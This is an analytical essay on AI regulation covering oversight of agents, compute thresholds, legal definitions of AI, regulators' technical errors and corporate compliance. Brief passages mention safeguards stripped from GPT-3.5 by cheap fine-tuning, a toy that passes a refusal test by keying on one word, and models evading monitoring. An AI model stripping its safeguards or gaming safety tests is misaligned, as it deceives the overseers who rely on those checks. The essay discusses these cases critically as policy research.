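
AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, are harder to oversee than systems that give one answer at a time. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) describe a financial adviser agent that looks up documents, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds. They argue that Article 14 assumes a person can step in before the system acts, and that this assumption does not hold for such agents.

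That is true of an agent running at full speed, but developers can make software wait. The system Paul and Nandy themselves propose pauses for human approval before any irreversible action. It carries out reversible actions of moderate risk immediately and queues them for later review. People check only a random sample of the rest.

The main constraint on human review is the reviewers' time. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs thirty seconds to check each one, the company needs more than ten full-time reviewers, and they will soon get bored. Checking a random sample takes much less time. If 1 per cent of the actions are faulty, a sample of 299 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty action. But the reviewer still has to recognise the fault. If automation bias makes reviewers miss half of all faults, they need a sample of 598 for the same chance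 of noticing one. Sampling also only helps reviewers discover that an agent has a problem, and by then most of the faulty actions have already taken effect.

### The regulators' doubts, and the case for accountability

Financial regulators have begun to question the "human in the loop", a person who approves or can stop each decision. In February 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had told the Bank of England that the approach no longer worked as firms expanded their use of AI. The industry has a motive for this view, because reviewers cost money. But officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, expressed similar doubts that May. According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), they suggested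 that keeping overall accountability matters more.

According to the law firm Freshfields, the FSB's list of sound practices describes six forms of human oversight. In the first, a person approves every decision, while in some others people handle only the exceptions. A bank should choose among them according to how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

Not every regulator has moved in this direction. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that in the same month, the European Banking Authority was meeting national authorities to make sure that human bankers adequately oversee work that AI is taking over, including repetitive back-office tasks. Bank executives had been promoting AI as a way to cut staff. The two positions are compatible if "adequate" oversight can mean supervising a process as a whole,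 but a bank will struggle to do even that if it has dismissed the people who understood the process.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that accuracy was never its only purpose. Someone refused a loan may want to explain that they missed two payments because they were in hospital, and they need a person who will listen and has the power to change the decision. If the decision was unlawful, somebody has to answer for it, and a court cannot discipline a model. On this view, requiring a human decision is a legal and moral choice that would be defensible even if reviewers never improved the average result.

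The reply is sound in principle, but Green shows how it can go wrong in practice. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false face recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, insisted that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The officers had certainly done poor work, but they had not chosen the system. The people who had could point to the human in the loop as proof that it was safe.

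Green therefore wants to place the duty on the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that its staff can oversee the system, and obtain public approval. The officials at the Bank of England and the FSB seem to be moving toward a similar approach, though without the requirement for public approval. An executive who is personally responsible for a lending model has good reason to find out whether its reviewers catch mistakes, for example by adding a few known ones to their queue each week and counting how many they flag.

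## Do compute thresholds and legal definitions pick out the right models?

Rules on data quality and human oversight only help if they apply to the right systems, so lawmakers have to define which systems the rules cover. For the most capable models, they have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For AI systems in general, the EU's AI Act relies on a definition in words.

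### Why regulators count operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the number of parameters (weights) in the model and the number of tokens in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When a language model processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. (Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and then only that fraction counts.) For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

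6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is below the 10²⁵ operations at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The same model would exceed that threshold if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

A model's capabilities are much harder to know in advance than its training compute, because testing them requires a trained model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) criticizes compute thresholds but explains their appeal. The thresholds are objective, authorities can apply them the same way to every company, and they allow intervention before anyone releases a dangerous system.

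Compute also used to be a good guide to capability. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that language models get steadily and predictably better at predicting text as training compute grows. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train that year. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which was far more capable, are around 2 × 10²⁵.

### The current thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties |
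|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | More than 10²³ operations, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Give information to companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model |
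| California's SB 53, large developers | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks |

California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025. California counts fine-tuning and later reinforcement learning toward the threshold, as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier (most advanced) models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law also uses 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois law adds yearly independent audits, according to Edinger's *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026).

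The Commission's lower threshold, 10²³ operations, is meant to identify general-purpose models, which the AI Act defines by their ability to perform many different tasks. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines illustrate the threshold with eight models of 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, trained with between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations. Models don't change abruptly at 10²³, but the Commission treats the number only as an indication. For example, a model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose even if its training took ten times as much compute. The threshold is best classed as a harmless simplification, as long as the Commission keeps making such exceptions.

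A law that relied only on a compute threshold could catch harmless software such as climate models, as Wang and colleagues object, but the European and Californian rules also require a model to be general in some way. Wang and colleagues also object that a threshold misses dangerous models that need less compute, which is a more serious problem.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed threshold

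Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would be a 216-fold gain over three years. A capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would then take about 4.6 × 10²², less than half the Commission's threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose. If the model with 70 billion parameters were trained then with the same amount of computation, it would still be below the systemic-risk threshold, but it would match a model that takes 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations today.

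*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three lower estimates. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold yearly gain, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over three years | Compute for what once took 10²⁵ |
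|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8× | 23× | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3× | 27× | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Amodei | 4× | 64× | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 216× | 4.6 × 10²² |

No single rate fits models of every size, because some improvements help large models far more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed relative to an older design by a factor of about 6 at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 at 10¹⁷. A small developer may therefore gain less than the table suggests. Still, even at the lowest estimate, a fixed threshold becomes more than twenty times as lenient after three years.

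Whether that matters depends on what the threshold is for. If lawmakers want to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon, for example, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. If they want to catch only the few most advanced models, it may have to rise, because companies keep buying more computing power. Orrick warned of this second problem in October 2025, saying that more and more models could cross California's threshold.

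Fourteen months later, the first problem looks more pressing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed the company's training compute figures. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, the count includes the training stages after the first.

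California requires a transparency report only for models above 10²⁶ operations, so most of these models appear not to need one. Anthropic's largest models could still have crossed that threshold, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on the post. In that case, the company would still be a frontier developer under the law, but it would not owe a report on a record-setting model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is ten times lower and may well still cover the strongest Claude models.

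The disclosure also weakens the argument that compute is easy to verify. Nesov had guessed that one family of Claude models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and now considers about a quarter of that plausible. An authority that can demand training records doesn't have to guess, but outsiders do, including a government looking for secret training runs abroad. If strong models need less computing power than outsiders believed, such runs are also easier to hide.

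Capability also depends on how a developer uses the compute. Radar Digital reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. A model can also do better on hard problems by reasoning for longer before answering, and no training threshold includes the compute used for that reasoning.

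### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that an authority only needs a threshold to choose which models to examine first. The authority can then use better tests, so the threshold itself doesn't have to measure danger. On this view, a threshold can be wrong about some models without being a misconception, just as an age limit for driving can be wrong about some drivers.

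The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ figure without a new law. The Commission can also classify a model below that figure as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users or its test results. A company whose model is above the figure may argue that it poses no such risk. The Commission's powers matter only if it uses them, and it could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

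California has less room to adjust. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. But the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Under the law, as reproduced in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before training. A compute threshold does well on all of these except perhaps verification. But the review is also supposed to keep the definitions up to date with technological developments, and the 10²⁶ threshold is keeping up poorly.

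Missing a model also does less harm under a disclosure law than under a licensing law. SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about risks for future policy, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). If the law misses a few models, legislators have less evidence, but nobody has approved a dangerous product. The weakness of this defence is that the evidence will be thinnest on efficient models, which legislators least expected.

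Lowering the threshold is one remedy. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ operations in November 2026. He said it would burden smaller developers and was about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models. According to Kaplan's figures four days later, most of the year's Claude models used less than a tenth of the compute Sacks had assumed for leading models. His concern about smaller developers is more reasonable, though a hobbyist could not afford a training run of 10²⁵ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million. California already uses its revenue test to exempt smaller companies from its heaviest duties.

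Other proposals replace compute thresholds or supplement them. A Michigan bill would cover companies that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. But a fixed cost threshold becomes outdated just as a compute threshold does, because training a model with less compute also costs less. Kaplan would combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI they already do. These measure the danger more directly, but most require a trained model.

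California may come to rely less on its threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow" and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

Later evidence shows that the 10²⁶ threshold no longer accurately describes frontier models. It was reasonable when California passed SB 53 in 2025, and the law's yearly review suggests that legislators expected it to become outdated. They will be at fault only if they leave it unchanged now. It is too early to say that the EU's 10²⁵ threshold is also outdated.

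### When does a modified model become a new one?

Thousands of companies fine-tune models that others have built. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines again use compute as an indicator, and look for a modification that takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A company that doesn't know the original figure can instead use a third of the relevant threshold (10²³ or 10²⁵ floating-point operations).

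For the model with 70 billion parameters, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or further training on 5 trillion tokens. A law firm that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of contracts uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, 50,000 times less. The rule spares such firms from documenting a model they did not build, which is a sensible legal choice.

But as a test for changes in risk, the rule rests on a factual error. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Such fine-tuning makes a model considerably more dangerous with almost no computation, and this was public knowledge nearly two years before the Commission published its guidelines. The word "indicative" lets the Commission still treat a small modification as significant, but a company that reads only the number will conclude that it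 has nothing to assess.

### Is logistic regression AI?

Legal definitions without numerical thresholds can also cover the wrong models. Wang and colleagues give the example of a New Mexico bill that defined AI broadly enough to include chatbots, then required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can list the factors in a credit model, such as income and savings, but there is no comparable list for a chatbot's answer.

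In February 2025, the Commission issued guidelines on what counts as an AI system under the AI Act. The Act's definition depends mainly on whether a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, but the Act also says the definition should not cover simpler traditional software. To separate the two, the Commission excluded several kinds of system, including some that rely on logistic regression and some that make simple predictions.

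Logistic regression is a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A lender might use

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × savings

The numbers b, w₁ and w₂ come from past loans, and a computer can find them with the same procedure it uses to train a neural network. The formula is itself the smallest possible neural network, with a single unit. If the lender adds a few more units between the inputs and the result, everyone would call the result a neural network, but no technical boundary separates it from the original formula.

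The guidelines wrongly describe linear and logistic regression as well-established optimisation methods. Both are models, and optimisation is the procedure that finds their weights. The guidelines accept that systems using these methods can infer, but exclude them from the definition because they do not go beyond "basic data processing", a phrase with no clear technical meaning. The guidelines treat many years of use as one sign of basic processing, but American banks were already using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s.

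The error could matter because many traditional credit scorecards are logistic regressions, and the AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. A bank could argue that its scorecard falls outside the Act, while a competitor whose neural network refuses nearly the same applicants would have to meet all the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The passage could also be read more narrowly, as excluding only software that speeds up or approximates mathematical calculations, in which case a scorecard would still be an AI system. The text does not make clear which reading the Commission intended, so a careful bank would not rely on the exclusion.

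A simple formula can still have a large effect on people. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, while a linear model that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67 per cent of the time. An exclusion for simple methods could exempt the linear model but not COMPAS, although a judge could use either to keep someone in jail.

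The Commission's exclusion of simple prediction software is easier to defend. Its examples include software that forecasts a price or a waiting time by averaging past values. The Commission acknowledges that such software learns from data in a trivial sense, so leaving it out is a legal choice and not a technical mistake. Few people would want a law on AI to cover it.

The Commission could have protected the helpdesk without excluding any method from the definition. The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, which do not include telling callers how long they will wait. A broad definition would therefore have placed little burden on the helpdesk, and the bank would have known whether the Act covered its scorecard.

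## Why do regulators make technical errors?

The Commission described logistic regression as an optimisation method, an error any statistician could have corrected, since it is a model. Regulators rarely publish the drafts and meeting notes that would show how such errors arise, so outsiders usually have to infer the cause from the finished text. This is risky because different causes can produce the same sentence. For example, an authority might write that a model contains no information about individuals. It might have thought of the model as being like a statistical report, accepted a company's claim, or found the conclusion convenient.

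### Comparisons with familiar things

If an analogy caused an error, we would expect the document to make the comparison and to draw a conclusion that depends on something true of the familiar object but not of the model. The Danish guidelines that compare a model to a statistical report meet both conditions, because such a report contains no memorised passages, while a model can.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar et al., 2025) argues that much AI regulation rests on a comparison with cars and drugs. A car that protects its passengers in an American crash test at 56 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds because, by the laws of physics, a slower crash exerts less force. No comparable theory predicts how a neural network will treat a new input. The paper's example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the regulator's test contains the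 word "help" and no safe one does, the toy can pass by refusing any request with that word. It may then answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb".

Stanovsky and colleagues have weaker evidence about regulators. They examined the AI Act, President Biden's executive order and other initiatives, found only general language about testing, and concluded that regulators "seem unaware" of the problem. They also quote Senator Richard Blumenthal, who listed airline, car and drug safety and added that "AI safety is no different". But Blumenthal is one legislator, and the researchers only "suspect" that ill-fitting metaphors are to blame. Drafters can also know about a problem without mentioning it in a law. The AI Act directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which suggests that someone had noticed the lack of good ones.

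They also go too far in calling it impossible to know whether any test, however large, indicates future behaviour. We can estimate a failure rate from a random sample without knowing what causes the failures. If the toy refuses all of 3,000 requests drawn at random from the dangerous requests that children really make, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand such requests. This estimate no longer holds if children start asking for different things, or if someone searches for a phrase that gets past the toy. The comparison with car crash tests is misleading because cars don't face the second problem in those tests.

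*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses proposals for AI bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the physics laboratory CERN. It argues that a loose analogy can usefully widen the range of policies people consider, but that copying a policy directly requires close similarity. The Danish authority applied a conclusion about one object directly to another, so its analogy had to be close.

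### Old wording and yes-or-no categories

Inherited wording is easy to trace by comparing a new text with an older one. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already let people have unlawfully processed data erased, and the GDPR extended that right. Nobody drafting the directive had model weights in mind. However, old wording produces an error only when an authority assumes the old procedure works on the new technology. The CFPB avoided this error in its 2022 circular, even though the older commentary was written for traditional scorecards.

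The Hamburg adviser Markus Wünschelbaum instead attributed the trouble over personal data to a "definite discrepancy" between the GDPR and AI models. "It's either personal data or it isn't," he told Bloomberg Tax. A model might reproduce someone's telephone number once in three attempts or once in three million, but if the law offers only two categories, an authority has to turn that probability into a yes or no.

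An official's own account of the reasoning is good evidence for this cause. However, Wünschelbaum was speaking for himself, six weeks after the Hamburg paper appeared, and may have been defending a conclusion that others had reached by different reasoning. Another sign would be a text that turns a qualified finding into an unqualified answer, such as the Article 29 Working Party's "No" for k-anonymity.

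Having only two legal categories does not make an error inevitable, however. A speed limit also divides a continuous quantity in two. The GDPR's test for identifiability depends on which means of identification are "reasonably likely" to be used, and the EDPB later set its threshold at an insignificant likelihood of extracting personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority could have set a similar threshold without denying that models memorise.

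### Words with two meanings

A word is probably causing trouble if two groups use it to classify the same things differently, or if one document uses it in two senses. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) looked for differences between groups in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, comparing two surveys of AI researchers with 40 policy documents. Some definitions compare AI to human thought or behaviour, while others describe a system that reasons correctly or achieves a set goal.

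| Measure | AI researchers | Policy documents |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions that compare AI to humans | 28% | 57% |
| Definitions that contain the word "human" | 28% | 62% |

The first survey had 98 participants, but only 18 wrote a definition, so the researchers' figures in the table are rough. Thirteen of the 18 did not compare AI to humans, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 90 per cent. The second survey is better evidence. It offered 86 researchers four sample definitions, and 65 per cent chose one that did not compare AI to humans. Fifteen of the 40 policy documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

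The documents came from governments, campaign groups and companies such as Microsoft, so the study shows how people write about AI policy rather than what officials believe. Krafft and colleagues also warned that definitions based on human abilities mostly fit hypothetical future technology. That was reasonable in 2019, but today's chatbots fit such definitions rather well.

Their example of number plate readers has aged better. Eighty per cent of the researchers agreed at least somewhat that these cameras use AI, whereas an earlier study had found that city employees did not consider them AI. A city could therefore pass a law on AI and overlook the cameras already on its streets. Krafft and colleagues recommended the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The AI Act's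 definition closely resembles a later version of the OECD's, yet the Commission still got logistic regression wrong, so a good definition does not by itself prevent technical errors.

The word "accuracy" is an example of the second sign, because the Commission confused two of its meanings in its reply about message scanning. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations on the other side of the debate, made much the same mistake. Its *Commissioner Johansson cannot be trusted with the EU's proposed CSA Regulation* notes that the commissioner's figure of 99.99 per cent describes precision, but then applies the figure to 450 million images a day and arrives at 45,000 false alarms. Precision concerns only the images the software flags, so if it flagged 10,000 in a day, about one would be a false alarm.

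The Commission wants scanning and EDRi opposes it, yet both made the same mistake, so a confusing word is a better explanation than a shared motive. The mistake even made the Commission's own proposal look worse.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) is more critical of such words. It argues that AI metaphors "actively shape" how regulators respond, and connects them with the industry's dominance of AI research and the speed of publication. However, it is a philosophical analysis, and it is easier to argue that a word is useful to companies than to show that it changed a particular rule.

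### Figures from the seller

Technical claims are easiest to trace when they rely on borrowed figures. The 99.9 per cent figure in the Commission's public infographic, for example, comes from Thorn, the company that sells the tool. According to EDRi, the Commission admitted in answer to a 2022 freedom of information request that it had never tested or verified the suppliers' numbers. EDRi also reports that Microsoft objected to the use of its 88 per cent figure for grooming detection, saying it was not a reliable indicator.

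EDRi campaigns against the law, but less partisan sources also describe close contact between the Commission and Thorn. Fortune (2023), citing an investigation by Balkan journalists, reports that Commissioner Ylva Johansson wrote to Thorn's director days before the proposal's launch that "We have shared many moments on the journey to this proposal". The European Ombudsman found that the Commission had committed maladministration by withholding all or part of four documents about Thorn, but the Commission still refused to release more. Euronews (2024) quotes the Ombudsman's conclusion that Thorn's input "significantly informed the Commission's decision-making".

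Thorn's figure may be correct, but the Commission relied on a seller for a number it could have tested, and then presented it to the public without stating the conditions under which it held.

### Claims made too early, and convenient ones

Publication dates usually show whether an authority wrote before the relevant research existed. The Working Party's "No" for k-anonymity is excusable because it predates that research, but Hamburg's theses and the Commission's rule on modified models both came after the research that contradicts them.

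Convenience is much harder to prove, since few officials will write down that they preferred a fact because it suited them. Indirect signs would be a series of errors that all favour the same policy, or a failure to look for problems where they were likely. Max Schrems accused Hamburg of the latter, telling Bloomberg Tax that its argument sounded like "if you shut your eyes it's not there". In its study of the scanning proposal, the European Parliament's research service (EPRS) made a milder version of the complaint, finding that the Commission had discussed the challenges of end-to-end encryption only to a limited extent, although they were central to the dispute.

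Wishful thinking can also be innocent. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) applies the economist Harold Demsetz's old criticism that policymakers compare real arrangements with an ideal and treat every gap as a defect. One of the fallacies Demsetz named is that "people could be different". The AI Act's drafters may have thought like this when they asked for error-free data and for overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The paper argues from examples and does not measure how common the fallacy is.

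### How much do officials know?

Several of these causes would do less damage if officials knew more about the technology. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) describes a YouGov poll of British members of Parliament in which only 23 per cent felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Only 6 per cent of the 108 members polled thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). Using AI doesn't seem to be enough to show legislators how to regulate it. Most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a poll in March 2026 used AI in their work, yet Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports continuing confusion about what the rules should be and who should make them.

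These polls measure confidence, which can differ from knowledge. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) compared the two among 358 current and future teachers in Taiwan and found that self-ratings did not align with test results. A less confident member of Parliament may understand more than a confident one. Legislators also generally don't write guidance, so even a test of their knowledge would reveal little about the specialists at a data protection authority.

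Written reports offer another way to study what policymakers think. For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) searched for AI committees in all 50 American states, found them in 31, and analysed reports from the 18 states that had them. They scored how deeply each report discussed benefits and risks in different parts of the economy, then compared the risks with a catalogue drawn from academic research. The reports emphasised benefits more than risks, and their discussion of risks was usually brief and unspecific. This may reflect ignorance, but committees can also leave out things their members know, and being vague is different from being wrong. Migineishvili and colleagues concede that neither the policymakers' view nor the researchers' is ideal.

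Expert information may also have to compete with stories for legislators' attention. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers e-mailed about 7,300 American state legislators, offering some a story about AI and others expert information. The stories attracted as much engagement as the expert information, but engaging with an e-mail is very different from drafting a law.

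### Which cause fits which case?

In the table, "documented" means that texts or dates show that the cause contributed to the error. Other causes may also have contributed.

| Case | Likely cause | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish view that a model holds no personal data | Familiar object | Documented | The guidelines compare it to a statistical report |
| Hamburg's theses on storage | Yes-or-no category | Partly documented | An adviser's personal remarks |
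| Hamburg's theses on storage | Convenience | Inferred | Critics' accusations |
| Treating a model like a database in deletion disputes | Old wording | Inferred | The right is older than the technology |
| "No" for k-anonymity | Written before the research | Documented | Dates of the opinion and the attack |
| "99.9%" accuracy for scanning tools | Seller's figure | Documented | Trail back to Thorn |
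| "0,1% false positive rate" | Word with two meanings | Inferred | Conflicting statements in one reply |
| Data "free of errors and complete" | Comparison with an ideal | Inferred | Wording of the draft |
| Overseers who resist automation bias | Comparison with an ideal | Inferred | Wording of Article 14 |
| Logistic regression as "optimisation" | Word with two meanings | Inferred | Wording of the guidelines |
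| Compute test for modified models | Convenience of a countable measure | Inferred | Earlier research on cheap fine-tuning |

Some causes, such as misunderstanding a word, rarely leave a written record, so the table probably understates their importance.

### Were these errors really legal choices?

Defenders of regulators could argue that most of the alleged errors are deliberate decisions about whom the law should protect. The computer scientist Florian Tramèr gave this view some support when he told Bloomberg Tax that whether memorisation matters "is ultimately a legal or a policy question". One way to test this view is to check whether the rule is still justified without the disputed factual statement.

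Many disputed rules impose duties rather than describe how the technology works. Examples include the CFPB's circular on models that lenders cannot explain and the EDPB task force's refusal to accept technical impossibility as an excuse. This distinction is a strong defence of regulators in the disputes about explanation and deletion, where engineers often objected to a duty as if it were a technical claim.

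This argument is weaker in other cases. A legal choice cannot make it true that a model never reproduces stored text, or that logistic regression is an optimisation method. The AI Act's data rule is harder to judge. Lawmakers later softened it, apparently to correct a mistake, but they might equally have started with a demanding text because they expected to bargain.

### Do companies mislead regulators?

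Another view is that the industry is more to blame than the officials. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that policymakers tend to assume AI products work, and so repeat marketing claims. For instance, policymakers might require a hiring tool to be fair without checking whether it can predict job performance at all.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" challenges the assumption that AI systems work. From a database of more than 800 incidents, it examines 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had caused the harm. It sorts the failures into impossible tasks (such as detecting criminality from a face), engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims by sellers. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud. New York's transport authority continued a face recognition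 programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 per cent.

Raji and colleagues selected incidents in which the technology had failed, so their collection cannot show what share of AI products fail. They also name partial exceptions, including American guidance on medical software and the draft AI Act, both of which address performance. Their description of fears of losing control of very capable AI as "extremely premature" is now dated, because AI has improved enormously since 2022. A regulator who assumes that AI does not work can now be as badly wrong as one who believes vendors' marketing.

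Critics of the AI industry can also spread its claims. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on American rules for AI that cannot do what its sellers promise, warns against "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts the hype. For example, a campaigner who says that an emotion detector will read everyone's thoughts promotes the product by implying that it works. The paper recommends asking for evidence that the product works.

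The earlier cases only partly support blaming companies for regulators' errors. Thorn's figure misled the public, and developers told the ICO that their models do not store personal data. But the ICO rejected that argument, Microsoft reportedly objected when the Commission relied on its number, and business groups were right that nobody could supply error-free data. Companies are more willing to correct regulators when the truth helps them. Testing companies' claims lets an agency use the corrections and discard the rest, instead of relying on whichever company it heard from last.

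## What did companies do in response?

Once an authority has published guidance, companies have to act on it whether or not its technical claims are right. Suppose an authority orders a chatbot company to erase everything its model has learned about Mia Müller, which the company cannot reliably do without retraining the model. It could respond in five ways:

- *Symbolic compliance* means adopting procedures that display conformity with a rule without achieving what the rule is for. The company appoints an erasure officer and sends Mia a confirmation, but leaves the model as it was.
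- *Substitution* means doing something feasible in place of what the authority demanded, such as adding an output filter that blocks her name.
- *Avoidance* means giving up the regulated technology, for example by withdrawing the chatbot from the country.
- *Over-compliance* means doing more than the law requires. The company might remove every Müller from its training data.
- *Relying on the most favourable authority* means citing a regulator elsewhere who holds that models contain no personal data.

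A filter can be an honest substitute or symbolic compliance, depending on whether the company tells Mia what the filter does or tells her that her data is gone.

### How firms' own procedures come to define the law

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at Berkeley, developed the best-known theory of symbolic compliance from American employment law, most fully in the 2016 book *Working Law*. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without spelling out what an employer had to do to prevent it. In Edelman's account, employers and their advisers filled the gap:

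1. Personnel managers and lawyers warned employers about lawsuits and recommended visible measures, such as a written policy and a complaints office.
2. Employers copied these measures from one another until every respectable company had them.
3. Employees came to see a complaints office as a sign that their employer was fair.
4. Judges did too, and accepted such measures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked.

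By then, employers had helped decide what the law demanded of them. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the law's meaning comes from inside the group it is supposed to regulate. Edelman and several colleagues examined more than a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such measures. Edelman did not think that all of them were empty, since a complaints office can settle real grievances, but there is a danger that courts will stop checking whether they work.

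Edelman's theory requires only that a law be vague, but a technical misconception could start the same process, because a company that cannot do what an authority asks has to find an alternative. This may have happened with deletion. Developers offered filters, and the CNIL now accepts robust ones where retraining would be disproportionate. The theory predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that the CNIL knew of nothing better. If authorities began to accept filters without testing them, that would support the theory.

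### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced an unusually detailed public record of how companies respond to a rule about algorithms. Since July 2023, the law has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

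For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers that autumn, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students did not apply for the jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

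The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. They may use no such tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover the one they use. Some may have hidden their audits in hard-to-find parts of their websites. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true. Of 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

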